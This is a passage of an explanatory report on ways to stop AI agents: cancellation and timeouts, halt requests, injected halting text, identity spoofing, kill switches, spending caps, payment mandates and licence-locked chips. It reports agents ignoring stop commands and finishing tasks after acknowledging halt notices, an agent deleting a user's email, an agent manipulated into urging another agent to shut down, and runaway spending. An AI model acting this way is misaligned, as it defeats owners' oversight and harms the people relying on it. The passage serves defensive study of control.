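In all six, Khan could cancel a run, get confirmation that it had stopped, and then see one of its actions take effect. In most of them this happened when the tool was running in a separate thread, a part of the program that runs alongside the rest. Cancelling made the program stop waiting for the tool but did not stop the tool. For the workshop, the screen would show "cancelled" and the varnish order would go through a moment later.

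Time limits had a similar fault. Three of the frameworks could report a timeout before the action took effect, so the action could still happen after the report. A fourth, CrewAI, reported the error only after the late action was complete. Resuming work caused a different problem in LangGraph. Both its Python and JavaScript versions restarted the interrupted step from the beginning, which repeated an action that had already happened.

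Khan ranks late actions, which an agent completes after being told to stop, as less serious than failures of approval, because usually only the one action under way is at stake. That ranking is fair for minor actions, but a single late bank transfer could matter a great deal. These failures also occur outside the laboratory. Khan collected 13 public incidents that included repeated and late actions.

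Some frameworks avoided particular faults, so none of the faults is inevitable. Khan's own remedy is a separate gate that every action must pass through. When someone cancels a run, the gate blocks any further action from it, whatever the framework is still doing. In the tests, the gate prevented every failure and added about a millisecond to each action. As with approval gates, this works only if the agent has no other route to its tools.

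### Asking the agent to stop

Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's AI laboratory, had an agent that began deleting her email and ignored her commands to stop. She could not stop it from her phone and, PC Gamer reported, had to run to the computer it was on. She stopped it there by ending the program. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), she said the agent had lost her instruction to ask first when the program condensed the earlier conversation to save space.

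Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, measured how often a request is enough to stop a running agent. Agents ran a routine health check on a server and received a notice to halt after their first or second command. None of the 40 agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini stopped. They ran about two and a half more commands on average, essentially the rest of the job.

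For half of these agents, the notice appeared at the end of a command's output, and none of them mentioned it. The other 20 received it more prominently, as a message in the conversation, and all of them acknowledged it but finished the task anyway. By contrast, Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 trials on the same task with the notice in the command output.

Munirathinam then compared requests to stop with a stop built into the agent program. The program scanned each tool result for the halt notice and, when it found one, ended the loop before the model could produce another tool call. This stopped all 120 runs across six models. When the agents only received the request, 28 of 120 runs stopped (23%), and the agents took 195 further actions in total.

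A program that ends its own loop will stop by design, so the perfect score mainly confirms that the code worked with six different models and didn't stop any of the 60 runs that had no halt notice. Most of the models were old by the time of the tests, and newer ones may comply more often. But a workshop owner should be able to stop an agent from buying varnish without first finding out how reliably its model obeys. Some agents may also have a reason to avoid being switched off, which makes a stop outside the model even more important.

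Asking the agent to stop is still a useful first step when there is time, because a cooperative agent can finish a half-written record and report what work remains. The owner can send the request and set the program to end 30 seconds later, whether or not the agent has complied.

### Text that tells other people's agents to halt

The varnish supplier has a harder problem because it can block the workshop's account but can't reach the agent program or the model. If an unknown agent were scraping customer details from its public pages, the supplier might want to put text on those pages to make it stop. Attackers already hijack agents with instructions hidden in web pages, and this approach would use the same weakness for defence.

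Lee, Kim and Park (2026), in *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, created a benchmark called KILLBENCH to see how well it works. It has 550 harmful tasks, such as collecting personal information, spreading misinformation and searching a site for security holes, and 250 harmless ones. All take place on test websites. There are four agent configurations:

- an ordinary agent that reads the text of web pages
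- an agent with instructions to ignore any halt message it finds
- an agent that can also see images of the pages
- an agent running on an "uncensored" model, from which someone has removed the safety training

Lee and colleagues tested four kinds of text for halting an agent: a fake system command, a legal notice against automated access, a string of characters produced by mathematical optimisation, and a text chosen by an automated search through many candidates, which was meant to convince the model that its task was illegitimate. On average, the searched text stopped 47% of harmful runs, the fake system command 46%, the legal notice 23% and the optimised string 4%.

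The choice of model mattered just as much. The rates below show how often agents stopped promptly after encountering the text, in harmful runs where they had not already refused the task.

| Model | Average over all texts and configurations | Ordinary agent, searched text | Agent with instructions to ignore halt messages, searched text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 46% | 83% | 19% |
| Grok-4.3 | 42% | 74% | 32% |
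| Qwen3.6 | 26% | 48% | 13% |
| Uncensored Qwen3.5 | 19% | 39% (uncensored agent) | Not tested |
| Gemma 4 | 9% | 22% | 1% |

The best result was 98%, for Grok-4.3 with images. But a criminal can add a few lines of instructions telling an agent to ignore halt messages, and the right-hand column shows how much that helps the criminal. The uncensored model, whose safety training had been removed, almost always ignored the legal notice but still obeyed the false system command in 36% of runs.

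Halting text would probably stop fewer agents on real websites. In the benchmark, every agent that got far enough saw the text, whereas a real agent might never open the page or might strip the text out. Some of the halts may also have had other causes, because GPT-5.2 refused about 62% of the harmful tasks without any halting text. Each combination was run only once, so small differences between them mean little.

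The bigger obstacle is that halting texts also stop legitimate agents. Lee and colleagues tested this effect only on GPT-5.2, which completed 79% of the harmless tasks when no halting text was present. The searched text reduced this to 22%, the legal notice to 1.6% and the false system command to 0.8%. With the optimised string, the model still completed 48%, but that string hardly stopped the harmful agents. They conclude that halting agents with such texts is probabilistic and depends strongly on the model, and that none of the texts selectively stopped harmful agents. A supplier that put the searched text on every page would block most of its customers' purchasing agents along with the scrapers.

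They suggest placing the text only where harm is concentrated, such as account settings, payment pages and bulk downloads. This would limit the damage, but the workshop's agent needs to use the payment page. Blocking an account or internet address is a better first measure for the supplier, because neither depends on how a model interprets the text.

### Who can give the command

An agent that stops too readily is also a problem. The case Perez recounts, of an agent that obeyed a stranger using its owner's name, comes from *Agents of Chaos*. A researcher had repeatedly asked the agent, Ash, for sensitive information about other people. Ash refused and referred the researcher to its owner, Chris. The researcher then changed their display name on the chat service Discord to "Chris". This failed in the same channel because Ash checked the account's user ID, which does not change with the display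 name.

The researcher next opened a new private channel, where the agent had no record of the earlier conversation and accepted the display name as proof of identity. The lost files included its memory and instructions. Shapira and colleagues also report that the agent complied with the request to shut down, but their published screenshot shows it only starting to prepare, so the evidence for the shutdown is weaker than the evidence that it lost its files and gave up administrative access.

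In another of their tests, an outsider persuaded Ash to adopt rules kept in an online document that the outsider could still edit. The new rules included a "security test day" for getting other agents to shut down, and Ash sent one of them a manipulative email. If agents accept stop commands as ordinary messages, anyone who can send a message, including another agent, can try to halt a business.

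Shapira and colleagues note that adding the owner's permanent user ID to the agent's instructions would partly fix the Discord problem, but other services may have no equivalent ID. A stronger solution keeps the decision away from the model. The owner logs in to a control panel with a password and a second proof of identity, such as a code from her phone, and the panel stops the program. The code shouldn't arrive by email if the agent can read the inbox.

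Too much security can also delay a stop, so it makes sense to set different requirements for different commands. In the workshop, any employee with a login could pause purchasing, since a mistaken pause usually causes only a short delay. Deleting files, changing credentials and restarting the agent would require the owner. Somebody who stole the foreman's login could then interrupt the varnish supply but not erase the agent's records or take it over. A second person also needs the authority to restart the agent, so that the workshop doesn't run out of glue while the owner is on holiday.

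### Commercial kill switches

Several software companies now sell tools for stopping agents that are already running. One is MuleSoft, a Salesforce subsidiary whose software connects business systems. Its Agent Kill Switch acts at the gateway between a company's agents and the models they use. *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents*, MuleSoft's instructions for administrators, describes how it works. Every request an agent sends to a model includes a signed token that identifies the agent. A detector flags the agent if it finds signs of trouble, such as leaks of personal data, attempts to gain extra privileges or malicious instructions hidden in content. A person then reviews the evidence and decides whether to quarantine the agent. If they do, the gateway refuses requests that carry the agent's identity until someone restores access.

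This design follows much of the advice above. The block works without the agent's cooperation, only users with the right permissions can apply it, and the system records who did so. The block can also stop one agent without taking down others on the same server.

MuleSoft's announcement promises more than its instructions describe. It says the company will block a quarantined agent at every model gateway at once and make automatic retries useless. According to the instructions, the block covers only gateways where an administrator has applied the kill switch policy, and the feature works only on gateways that customers manage themselves. The announcement also says customers can stop a single request, a session, an agent or their whole system, but the instructions explain only how to quarantine an agent.

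MuleSoft also claims that its product restores an agent to the exact state it was in before the stop. Even if it does, a supplier may have cancelled an unpaid order or sold the last of the varnish in the meantime. The company gives no test results for how quickly a block takes effect, how many misbehaving agents the detector misses, or what happens to actions already under way.

The instructions show some ways the system could fail. An administrator has to enter the same identity rule in both the detector and the kill switch. If the two differ, the company may flag one identity and block another. Nothing goes into quarantine without human review, so somebody has to be on duty to read an alert on a Saturday. The switch mainly blocks access to models. If the workshop used it, the agent could get no further output, but any script it had left running could still use its supplier logins.

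Other products put the stop control where the agent works. While its AI Kill Switch was still in development, ServiceNow, which sells software for managing office tasks, advised customers to open the menu on a running workflow and choose "Cancel". Any employee handling the task could do this without an administrator, though Khan's results are a reason to check afterwards that no further actions went through.

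MuleSoft advises customers to practise stopping and restoring an agent that isn't doing real work, so that they have done it before an emergency. The workshop could do this with a dummy supplier account. The owner would start a large order, wait until a sub-agent is running and another order is in the queue, and then press stop. She would record how long the agent kept acting after that, compare the dummy supplier's orders with the agent's log, and check whether anything restarted overnight. The exercise is worth repeating whenever she adds a tool, changes the model or updates the agent program.

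## Spending limits and withdrawal of funds

A spending cap limits the money or paid computing an agent can use, and blocks further use once the agent reaches the limit. Unlike a stop button, it works even if nobody has noticed a problem. It also works whatever the cause, because an agent stuck in a loop and an agent under an attacker's control both cost money to run.

### Three bills

The workshop pays three kinds of bill for its agent, and refusing to pay has a different effect for each. The AI company charges for the model by the token, a fragment of text often shorter than a word. The cloud company charges for the server by the hour, and the suppliers charge the card for varnish and glue.

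| What the agent uses | Who charges for it | What happens when the money stops |
|---|---|---|
| The model | The AI company | With prepaid credit, calls fail once the credit runs out. With a monthly invoice, they continue until the company suspends the account. |
| The server | The cloud company | It usually keeps running, and the debt grows, until the company suspends the account. |
| Varnish and glue | The suppliers, through the card | The bank declines the next order. |

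Prepaid credit is a stronger control than an invoice, as long as it does not refill automatically. Branden Jenkins, who runs the billing-software company Maxio, found that his agent had wasted $1,000 of tokens over a weekend, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *This CEO caught his AI agent wasting $1,000 in tokens*. Jenkins had set the agent's balance to charge his card another $1,000 whenever it ran out, writes Churchill (2026), in *The token wallet that refilled itself*. This setting put no limit on the total the agent could spend.

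Another agent spent far more in far less time, running up a bill of about $50,000 in under an hour with no attacker involved. Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Google's security consultants, describes the case, which is also covered in *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (Pogorelec, 2026). A financial-services company was using the agent to resolve anomalies in its accounts. According to *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026), the agent came across a corrupted value, the tool it called to format the record failed, and it kept trying to fix the problem. It made over 15,000 paid calls at roughly $3 each, disrupting live transactions.

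*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed cases of agents overrunning their budgets between 2023 and 2026, in software from 21 projects. A retry loop that costs a few cents per attempt can end up costing thousands of dollars before anybody notices. Khan found the cases in public bug reports, so they show that the fault recurs in independently written software but not how common it is.

### Reserving the cost before each call

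The safest kind of cap sets money aside before the agent spends it. Suppose the workshop's agent has $1.00 left of its daily allowance for model use:

1. The agent program works out the most that the next call could cost. The text it will send costs $0.10, and the longest reply it will accept costs $0.40, so the maximum is $0.50.
2. It compares this with the $1.00 that remains. If the call did not fit, the program would refuse to send it.
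3. It reserves the $0.50, so that no other part of the agent can spend it.
4. It sends the call.
5. The AI company reports the actual cost, which is $0.12. The program deducts that and releases the other $0.38, leaving $0.88.
6. If the connection fails and the program cannot tell what the company charged, it deducts the full $0.50.

*Agent libOS* (2026), a design for software that runs agents, distinguishes reserving a call's cost from only comparing that cost with the balance. Comparison alone can fail when several sub-agents run at once. If three sub-agents each check a $1.00 balance before any of them spends, each can then make a $0.50 call, for a total of $1.50. In one of Khan's tests, sub-agents that shared an unprotected counter exceeded their cap in all 30 runs. They never exceeded it when only one sub-agent could update the counter at a time.

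Another solution is to divide the money in advance. *EP Bounded Capabilities* (2026), a proposed internet standard from the IETF, requires an agent that delegates work to transfer part of its own budget to each sub-agent. The sub-agents' shares can never add up to more than the agent had.

Reserving the maximum ties up money that the agent will not need. Khan's default method reserved four to six times the actual cost of a call. If 50 agents each reserve $1 for a call that costs $0.20, they tie up $50 to spend $10, and the program may refuse other calls that the budget could have covered. Counting the tokens exactly brought Khan's reservations close to the actual cost, but added 0.9 to 1.7 seconds to each call.

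The estimate also has to be a true maximum. Some models produce hidden reasoning before they answer, and their providers charge for it even though the program's limit on reply length does not cover it. For these models, Khan recommends relying mainly on the provider's controls on reasoning, with reservation as a second layer.

### Reading the bill afterwards

Many caps instead add up what the agent has already spent and block the agent once the total passes the limit. How well this works depends on the metering delay, which is the time between the agent spending money and the charge appearing in the billing data.

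Suppose a company runs 50 agents that each spend $2 a minute, with a cap of $1,000 and billing data that arrive an hour late. The agents start at ten o'clock and reach the cap at 10:10. The data do not show this until 11:10, by which time the agents have spent $7,000. The overspend is the number of agents times their rate of spending times the delay:

50 × $2 × 60 = $6,000

A five-minute delay would reduce the overspend to $500, while a one-day delay would raise it to $144,000. If money were reserved before each call, each agent would stop when the remaining money could not cover its next call, and total spending would stay within $1,000.

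The company could compensate for the delay by setting its cap $6,000 below what it can afford to lose. That is reasonable with a budget of $100,000 but impossible with one of $1,000. The $6,000 margin is also enough only if the agent keeps spending at its usual rate, and a runaway agent may spend much faster. The accounting agent in Mandiant's report did all its damage in under an hour, so billing data that arrived an hour late would have shown none of the damage until it was over.

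Some apparent spending caps do not stop spending. A budget on Google Cloud sends alerts by default and leaves the service running. Morales, in Tom's Hardware, reports that a customer woke up to an $18,000 bill despite a $7 budget and a $1,400 spending cap, after an attacker sent 60,000 requests with a forgotten public key. The customer needed several days to reach a person in support, and Google eventually waived the charge, according to the news digest Tech & Business. The cause was theft, but a runaway agent could have got past the same controls.

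### Signed permission to pay

A cap on model use does not limit what the agent buys. Payment companies are developing mandates to control purchases. These are signed digital permissions that set how much an agent may pay, to whom and until when. Google launched one such scheme, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets standards for secure logins.

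AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* starts from the assumption that nobody can reliably prevent malicious text from hijacking an agent. It therefore treats every agent as a potential attacker and relies on other software to check the agent's purchases. Suppose the workshop's owner is going to a trade fair and wants twenty tins of varnish if the price falls to $30 a tin:

1. The agent drafts a mandate for twenty tins from one supplier, for at most $600, which expires on Friday.
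2. An ordinary screen, with no AI model behind it, shows her the terms. She approves them with her fingerprint, and the software signs the mandate. It names the agent's own signing key, so another agent that copied the mandate could not use it.
3. On Thursday the price falls. The agent fills a basket, and the supplier signs the basket to confirm its contents and price.
4. The agent signs a second mandate for this exact basket and sends it, with the owner's, to the company that holds her card details, such as a digital wallet.
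5. The wallet checks the amount, the supplier and the expiry date. The card network may check them too. If they match, the wallet releases a payment credential for this purchase only.
6. The supplier checks that the basket matches what she allowed, its payment processor checks that the credential belongs to this basket, and both issue signed receipts.

The supplier's check would reject an order for 200 tins, and the wallet would reject a $900 order. The agent could still buy varnish that the workshop does not need, but only up to $600 worth.

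AP2's *Payment Mandate*, the specification's section on permission to pay, gives an example in which an agent may spend up to $200 at one shop within one hour and buys a $199 pair of shoes. For repeated purchases, a mandate can set a total budget, a frequency and a maximum number of payments. Whoever checks the mandate then has to keep a running total.

The specification is only at version 0.2, and its examples use units inconsistently. It defines the limit on a single payment in cents, and the shoe example correctly writes $200 as 20000. But a shorter example gives a limit of 100.50, which is not a whole number of cents. Software that confused dollars with cents could set a limit a hundred times too high.

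Double spending, where an agent might try to use one $600 mandate for two orders, is a more serious weakness. AP2 requires the ordinary code around the agent's model to refuse a second signature unless the first purchase has been rejected. Wallets and card networks may also block overlapping purchases, but they do not have to. If they don't, the owner is relying on software from the agent's provider to prevent the agent from spending $1,200.

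### Card networks and cancelled permissions

The card networks are building similar controls into their existing systems. Visa offers consumer shopping agents substitute card details, along with purchase instructions that the consumer has approved with a passkey, a login method that typically uses a fingerprint, face or PIN. The *Agentic Commerce Platform Developer Guide* from Cybersource, a Visa subsidiary, includes sample requests to buy a list of school supplies for under $100 and to find well-reviewed running shoes for up to $150. A payment network can enforce the price limit on the shoes, but it can't check whether they are well reviewed.

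Mastercard formats its substitute details to fit ordinary card fields, so an agent can pay at a shop's existing checkout. Eco, a payments company, says the network checks the session, spending limit and merchant before it authorises the payment. Mastercard's separate draft standard, *Verifiable Intent (VI)*, creates a signed record of whether an agent stayed within its user's instructions. This record helps settle disputes but does not itself stop a payment.

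Cancelling a mandate early is harder than letting it expire. Deleting the owner's copy does nothing if the agent still has the signed original. Whoever checks the mandate has to know that the owner has cancelled it. AP2 leaves the management of active mandates mostly to the agent's provider, and its *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* recommends that mandates expire as soon as the task allows.

Cancelling substitute card details is a more direct way to stop an agent's spending, because the details pass through the network every time the agent pays. Visa issues separate details for each agent and provides tools to manage them afterwards. Eco says that a Mastercard customer can cut off a misbehaving agent without changing their own card, which keeps working.

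### Freezing an account

If the workshop's agent pays with an ordinary card, the owner's quickest option is to freeze the card in her banking app. New payments then fail, but payments the bank has already authorised will normally go through, and some banks let existing subscriptions continue. The freeze also blocks everyone else who uses the card, so the agent should have its own card, or its own account with a small balance.

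The agent can keep working after the owner freezes its card. It can still use the model on the AI company's monthly invoice, email suppliers, and order varnish from any supplier that gives the workshop thirty days to pay. To cut off all the agent's funds, the owner needs a list of every account it can spend from, including credit with suppliers.

Setting limits requires the same list. Two cards capped at $1,000 each and a $1,000 credit line with a supplier together allow $3,000 of spending. Separate limits for each supplier also add up, even if every payment is small. The payment provider Dakota points out that each new payee brings a new budget, so it requires an overall ceiling whenever a customer adds a payee.

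### Money outside the owner's control

A spending cap set by an agent's owner does not limit what the agent spends on somebody else's account. Criminals already steal companies' access to AI models and leave the companies to pay the bill. *The Rise of LLMJacking* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026) describes losses of hundreds of thousands of dollars, and *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day. An agent running on a stolen API key would cost its operator nothing, and only the victim or the AI company could cut off its funding.

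An agent that sells a service and keeps the proceeds in an account it controls can also keep running after its owner stops sending money. Cryptocurrency makes this easier, because whoever holds a wallet's secret key can pay without a bank's permission. AP2's documentation includes a sample in which an agent makes such a payment with no user present. The companies that issue the largest stablecoins (cryptocurrencies tied to an ordinary currency) can still freeze the coins at a particular address, but they would first need to know which address belongs to the agent.

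Completed payments can also be hard to recover. A cardholder can dispute a charge, but bank transfers and cryptocurrency payments are usually final unless the recipient agrees to return the money. Even with a card, a mandate may weaken the owner's case. If the agent misunderstood her and bought the wrong varnish within the agreed limits, the supplier has signed evidence that she authorised the purchase.

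The size of the bill is also a poor measure of the harm. Deleting the workshop's customer records might cost a few cents in model use, so a spending cap cannot replace an approval gate for actions like that.

### Running out halfway

A hard cap can stop useful work at a bad moment. If the agent runs out of money halfway through moving the stock list to a new system, the workshop may have two incomplete lists and no agent to reconcile them. The owner could keep the hard cap at $1,000 and add a lower limit at $900, after which the agent starts no new tasks and uses the remaining $100 to finish and record what is under way.

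An agent may not warn its user that a task is going badly. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang et al., 2026) tested how well five leading agents could predict their remaining costs in four environments. The agents were consistently too optimistic and kept spending on tasks that were unlikely to succeed. Agents that were better at the tasks were only somewhat better at judging the budget (a correlation of about 0.35), but training improved their judgment.

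An owner who receives a request for more money should check what the agent has completed before she agrees. Otherwise, approval fatigue can lead her to approve every request automatically, so that the cap no longer limits spending. If the agent has spent $900 and moved a tenth of the stock list, another $100 will probably not finish the job.

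## Chips that need a renewed licence to run

An agent that earns its own money or runs on stolen computing power doesn't need its owner's money, but it still needs chips. Several researchers have proposed AI chips that work only while their operating licence is valid. The licence issuer could then stop the chips by declining to renew their licences.

The proposal targets chips that nobody can reach. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, points out that an "off" signal cannot reliably reach a chip that is in an unknown place, physically shielded and not connected to the internet. Hiding a chip this way makes it stop sooner if it needs renewals, because they cannot reach it either.

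### From challenge to countdown

Suppose a data centre has just switched on a chip of Petrie's design, and the licensing authority grants 24 hours of use at a time:

1. The chip starts with a usage allowance of zero, so it can't do any useful work yet.
2. It generates a challenge, a random number so long that it will almost certainly never produce the same one again. The data centre sends this number to the authority.
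3. If the authority approves, it uses a secret key to sign a licence that is valid only for that number.
4. The chip checks the signature with a matching public key, which the manufacturer has wired permanently into the circuit. The public key can verify a licence but can't create one.
5. If the signature is valid, the chip adds a day's use to its allowance, then subtracts one unit for each operation it performs.
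6. When the allowance reaches zero, the chip stops until it receives another licence.

The fresh challenge prevents the owner from using a licence twice. Yesterday's licence answers yesterday's challenge, so it fails the check today.

Petrie's chip counts operations rather than hours. A 24-hour licence permits the number of operations the chip could perform in a day at full speed, so at half speed it would last two days. A deadline in hours needs a trustworthy clock, which *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) lists as a requirement for one rival design. The allowance also returns to zero whenever the chip loses power, so a data centre would need new licences to resume work after a grid outage that outlasts its backup batteries and generators.

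### One lock or thousands

The designs differ mainly in where they put the check.

| Design | Where the check takes place | What else it could enforce | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS security module | One module on each chip | Up-to-date software | An attacker has only one module to defeat |
| Embedded off-switches | Thousands of small blocks across the chip | Later versions might allow only approved models | Each block has little room for defences |
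| Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees | A separate processor, sealed in an enclosure with the chip | Rules about the chip's data and instructions | The processor is a single point of failure and may slow the chip |

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research organisation, described the first design in *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024). Its module would block a chip that lacked a current licence or current firmware, the basic software that controls a device. Owners would therefore have to install security fixes to keep their chips working.

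Petrie splits the licence check among thousands of independent blocks, each of which controls a simple but essential function, such as sending data left or right inside the chip. If enough blocks lack a licence, the chip's calculations come out wrong. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in an NVIDIA H100, a common AI chip. One of Petrie's calculations assumes a million chips with 1,000 blocks each and two licences per block per day, which comes to two billion licences a day, or about 23,000 a second.

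The third and most ambitious design, from *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), puts a "guarantee processor" between the AI chip and the outside world, where it can inspect everything going in and out. It could, for example, confirm how much computing a developer had used without revealing the developer's data. It could also block the chip if the owner failed to install a firmware update about every three months.

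### What engineers have built

None of the three exists as a working chip. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rates 20 ways to control AI through hardware on a four-point scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". Hardware off-switches and hardware-enforced licences both fall in the third category, "requires R&D", meaning they are technically plausible but have no working prototype.

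Many of the parts already exist. The H100 has cryptographic keys installed at the factory, checks that its firmware is genuine when it starts, and can prove to a remote computer what software it is running. Intel has sold processors with features that customers unlock by paying for a licence. Ansari compares these processors to a RAND proposal under which an AI chip with an expired licence would run at 1% of its normal performance. Fist (2024) reports that in November 2023 the Future of Life Institute and the security company Mithril Security used the security module of an ordinary Intel processor to restrict the use of an AI model.

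These features mostly protect a chip's owner or its users from outsiders. An operating licence has to withstand attacks by the owner, who has physical access to the chip and no time limit. CNAS estimates that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to close the gap, and Ansari cites a further four years for the new chips to become widespread. If work began in January 2027, licensed chips would be common between mid-2032 and the start of 2035.

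CNAS suggests starting sooner with a weaker version, using firmware updates to add a simple licence to chips bound for countries where smuggling is likely. The next generation of chips would be tamper-evident, so that an inspector could see if somebody had interfered with one, and later generations would be designed to prevent interference.

### How long a licence should last

A short licence stops chips quickly after a refusal, but it also stops them quickly when the licensing service breaks down.

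Suppose every licence lasts 24 hours, chips renew only when their licences run out, and expiry times are spread evenly through the day. If the authority refuses all renewals from noon, some chips stop almost at once, half have stopped by midnight, and the last stops at noon the next day. If instead the authority wants the chips to run but its servers fail for six hours, a quarter of the chips (6/24) stop because they were due to renew in that time.

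| Licence length | Average running time after a refusal | Longest running time after a refusal | Chips halted by a 6-hour failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 1 hour | All |
| 24 hours | 12 hours | 24 hours | 25% |
| 7 days | 3.5 days | 7 days | 3.6% |
| 90 days | 45 days | 90 days | 0.3% |

Nitzberg's idea of a signal every minute is at the extreme end of this scale. It would stop every chip within a minute of a refusal or a network fault. Petrie favours licences that last for days, which would leave time to restore communications or, if necessary, carry the licences to the data centre on a storage device.

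Renewing early lets chips keep running through a short failure. If each chip tops up its allowance to 24 hours every 12 hours, it always has at least 12 hours left, so a six-hour failure stops nothing. The longest wait after a refusal is still 24 hours, but no chip stops in the first 12 hours, so the average wait rises from 12 hours to 18. The authority would also have to limit each top-up, because in Petrie's design every valid licence adds to the allowance and an owner could otherwise stockpile licences.

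If the expiry times are spread out, a training job that can't continue without all of its 1,000 chips will lose the first one about a minute and a half after a refusal, on average. That is useful if the aim is to stop the job, but an accidental failure could interrupt far more than a quarter of such jobs. The authority could reduce this damage by giving all the chips in one building the same expiry time, so that a six-hour failure would stop only a quarter of the buildings.

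Even a one-hour licence is too slow for many incidents. Mandiant's accounting agent ran up its $50,000 bill in under an hour. Refusing to renew a licence, like shutting down the model's servers, is also far too broad a way to stop the workshop's varnish orders. Licences make more sense for smuggled chips, or for a dangerous system that no quicker method can reach, if stopping it within a day could still prevent most of the harm.

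### Old chips and broken locks

The chips already in use have no such locks. A firmware update could add a licence requirement to some of them, but an owner who wanted to avoid it would presumably not install the update. Petrie accepts that new hardware takes years to design and longer to replace the old.

Growth in computing power would partly reduce the problem of older chips that don't need a licence. Petrie cites an estimate that the total computing power of NVIDIA's chips doubles every ten months. If that rate continued and every new chip needed a licence, unlicensed chips would provide only about 6% of the total after 40 months. But that 6% would equal the total computing power of NVIDIA's chips on the day the rule began, so anyone who wanted to avoid the rule could still find plenty.

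An attacker might also tamper with a chip physically, by disturbing its voltage at the right moment to make it skip a check or by editing its circuits with a beam of charged particles. Someone attacking a computer normally needs to succeed only once, but under Petrie's design they have to defeat most of the blocks on a chip without damaging the circuits beside them, then do the same to the next chip.

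Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors leave enough room for defences against voltage attacks and against eavesdropping on a block's power use. Eavesdropping matters less for Petrie's main design, whose blocks hold only public keys, than for the backup designs that store secret keys. Voltage attacks could threaten either kind of design.

The lock doesn't have to be perfect. Petrie aims to prevent a secret project with a budget of $1 billion from unlocking more than 10,000 chips, so unlocking each chip would have to cost at least $100,000. *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of a US bill by the campaign group Center for AI Safety Action Fund, estimates that smugglers took 140,000 chips worth $5–7 billion into China in 2024, or about $36,000–50,000 each. At $100,000 per chip for unlocking, a smuggler would do better to look for older chips that need no licence.

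Governments are harder to defend against. Ansari argues that even a state with specialised laboratories couldn't edit thousands of chips one at a time, and that the more serious danger is a hidden flaw added to all of them during design or manufacture. Petrie proposes taking apart a sample of finished chips to look for such flaws. In *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) found that no single technique gives enough protection and recommended several layers of defence.

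For international agreements, Ansari proposes a more achievable standard based on nuclear inspections. A country might unlock its own chips, but it should not be able to do so without leaving evidence for inspectors to find.

### Who holds the keys

A thief who stole the authority's signing key could issue unlimited licences without touching a chip. Petrie proposes storing keys in specialised secure hardware and using a different key for each batch of chips, so that one theft would expose only one batch. But the authority can't replace the matching public key, which is part of the circuit, so the affected blocks would accept the thief's licences for as long as the blocks worked.

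Losing the keys would be just as serious, because the chips could never run again. Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places, although each backup is another copy that someone could steal.

Dividing the power to sign licences addresses several of these risks. Suppose five organisations each hold a key and a licence needs any three signatures. A thief with one stolen key can't issue a licence, and one organisation whose servers have failed doesn't stop any chips. One government also can't shut down another country's data centres by itself. If a licence needed all five signatures, any one of the five could halt every chip, either deliberately or by failing to answer.

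Petrie, Aarne and colleagues suggest requiring either all or a majority of an agreed group of governments to approve each licence renewal. Ansari classes a related scheme, in which several parties must approve a training run before it starts, as "speculative". Nobody has built a prototype or settled what should happen when one party doesn't respond.

Key holders could withhold licences from a business rival, a university or a political opponent, and Ansari warns that large AI companies might influence the rules to keep competitors out. Cryptography can ensure that three organisations agree to a refusal, but not that they have a good reason. Petrie treats how the authority should decide as outside the design. A workable scheme would need at least published grounds for refusal and an appeal that finishes before the licence expires, which is another argument against very short licences.

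Countries that import chips have the most reason to worry, because the United States currently dominates the supply and would be able to switch off computers abroad. Emergency powers over its own AI developers don't give it that ability. The usual model for such schemes is the International Atomic Energy Agency, but its inspectors work with a country's consent and can't turn off its reactors remotely.

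Some of that distrust exists without any licensing scheme. According to CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips*, China's internet regulator demanded documents from NVIDIA about an alleged remote kill switch in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. NVIDIA denied that the chip had one. Open designs and shared keys might reassure some buyers, but a country that can make its own chips may prefer to do so, and strict controls could encourage it to try.

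### NVIDIA's objection and the bills in Congress

NVIDIA opposes such controls. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, published in August 2025, its security chief, David Reber Jr., calls built-in kill switches "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and a single point of failure that would damage trust in American technology. He compares them to letting a car dealer keep a remote control for the buyer's parking brake. He also cites the Clipper Chip, a US government encryption chip from 1993 that let the authorities read protected messages. Researchers soon found serious flaws in it.

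Part of this argument doesn't apply to the licensing proposals. Reber mostly attacks secret controls that somebody could use without the owner's knowledge, while CNAS and Petrie describe an open system that doesn't need to read the owner's data. A hacker who broke into the chip's communications couldn't send it an "off" command, because the design has none, but could block renewals or attack the licensing service. A fault in the locks could also stop legitimate work worldwide. Reber's objection about a single point of failure therefore still applies, and so does his objection about consent, since an owner who knows about the lock still can't remove it.

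The Chip Security Act, the main US proposal on chip security, would make exporters verify that advanced AI chips haven't been illegally diverted, but it wouldn't require chips to have licences to run. Exporters could verify this through inspections, company declarations or location checks. In a location check, the chip answers a signal from a trusted server, and the delay shows roughly how far away the chip is. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says prototypes already run on H100 chips and can place a chip to within about 50 miles. A location check could reveal that a chip had moved to China but wouldn't stop it from working there.

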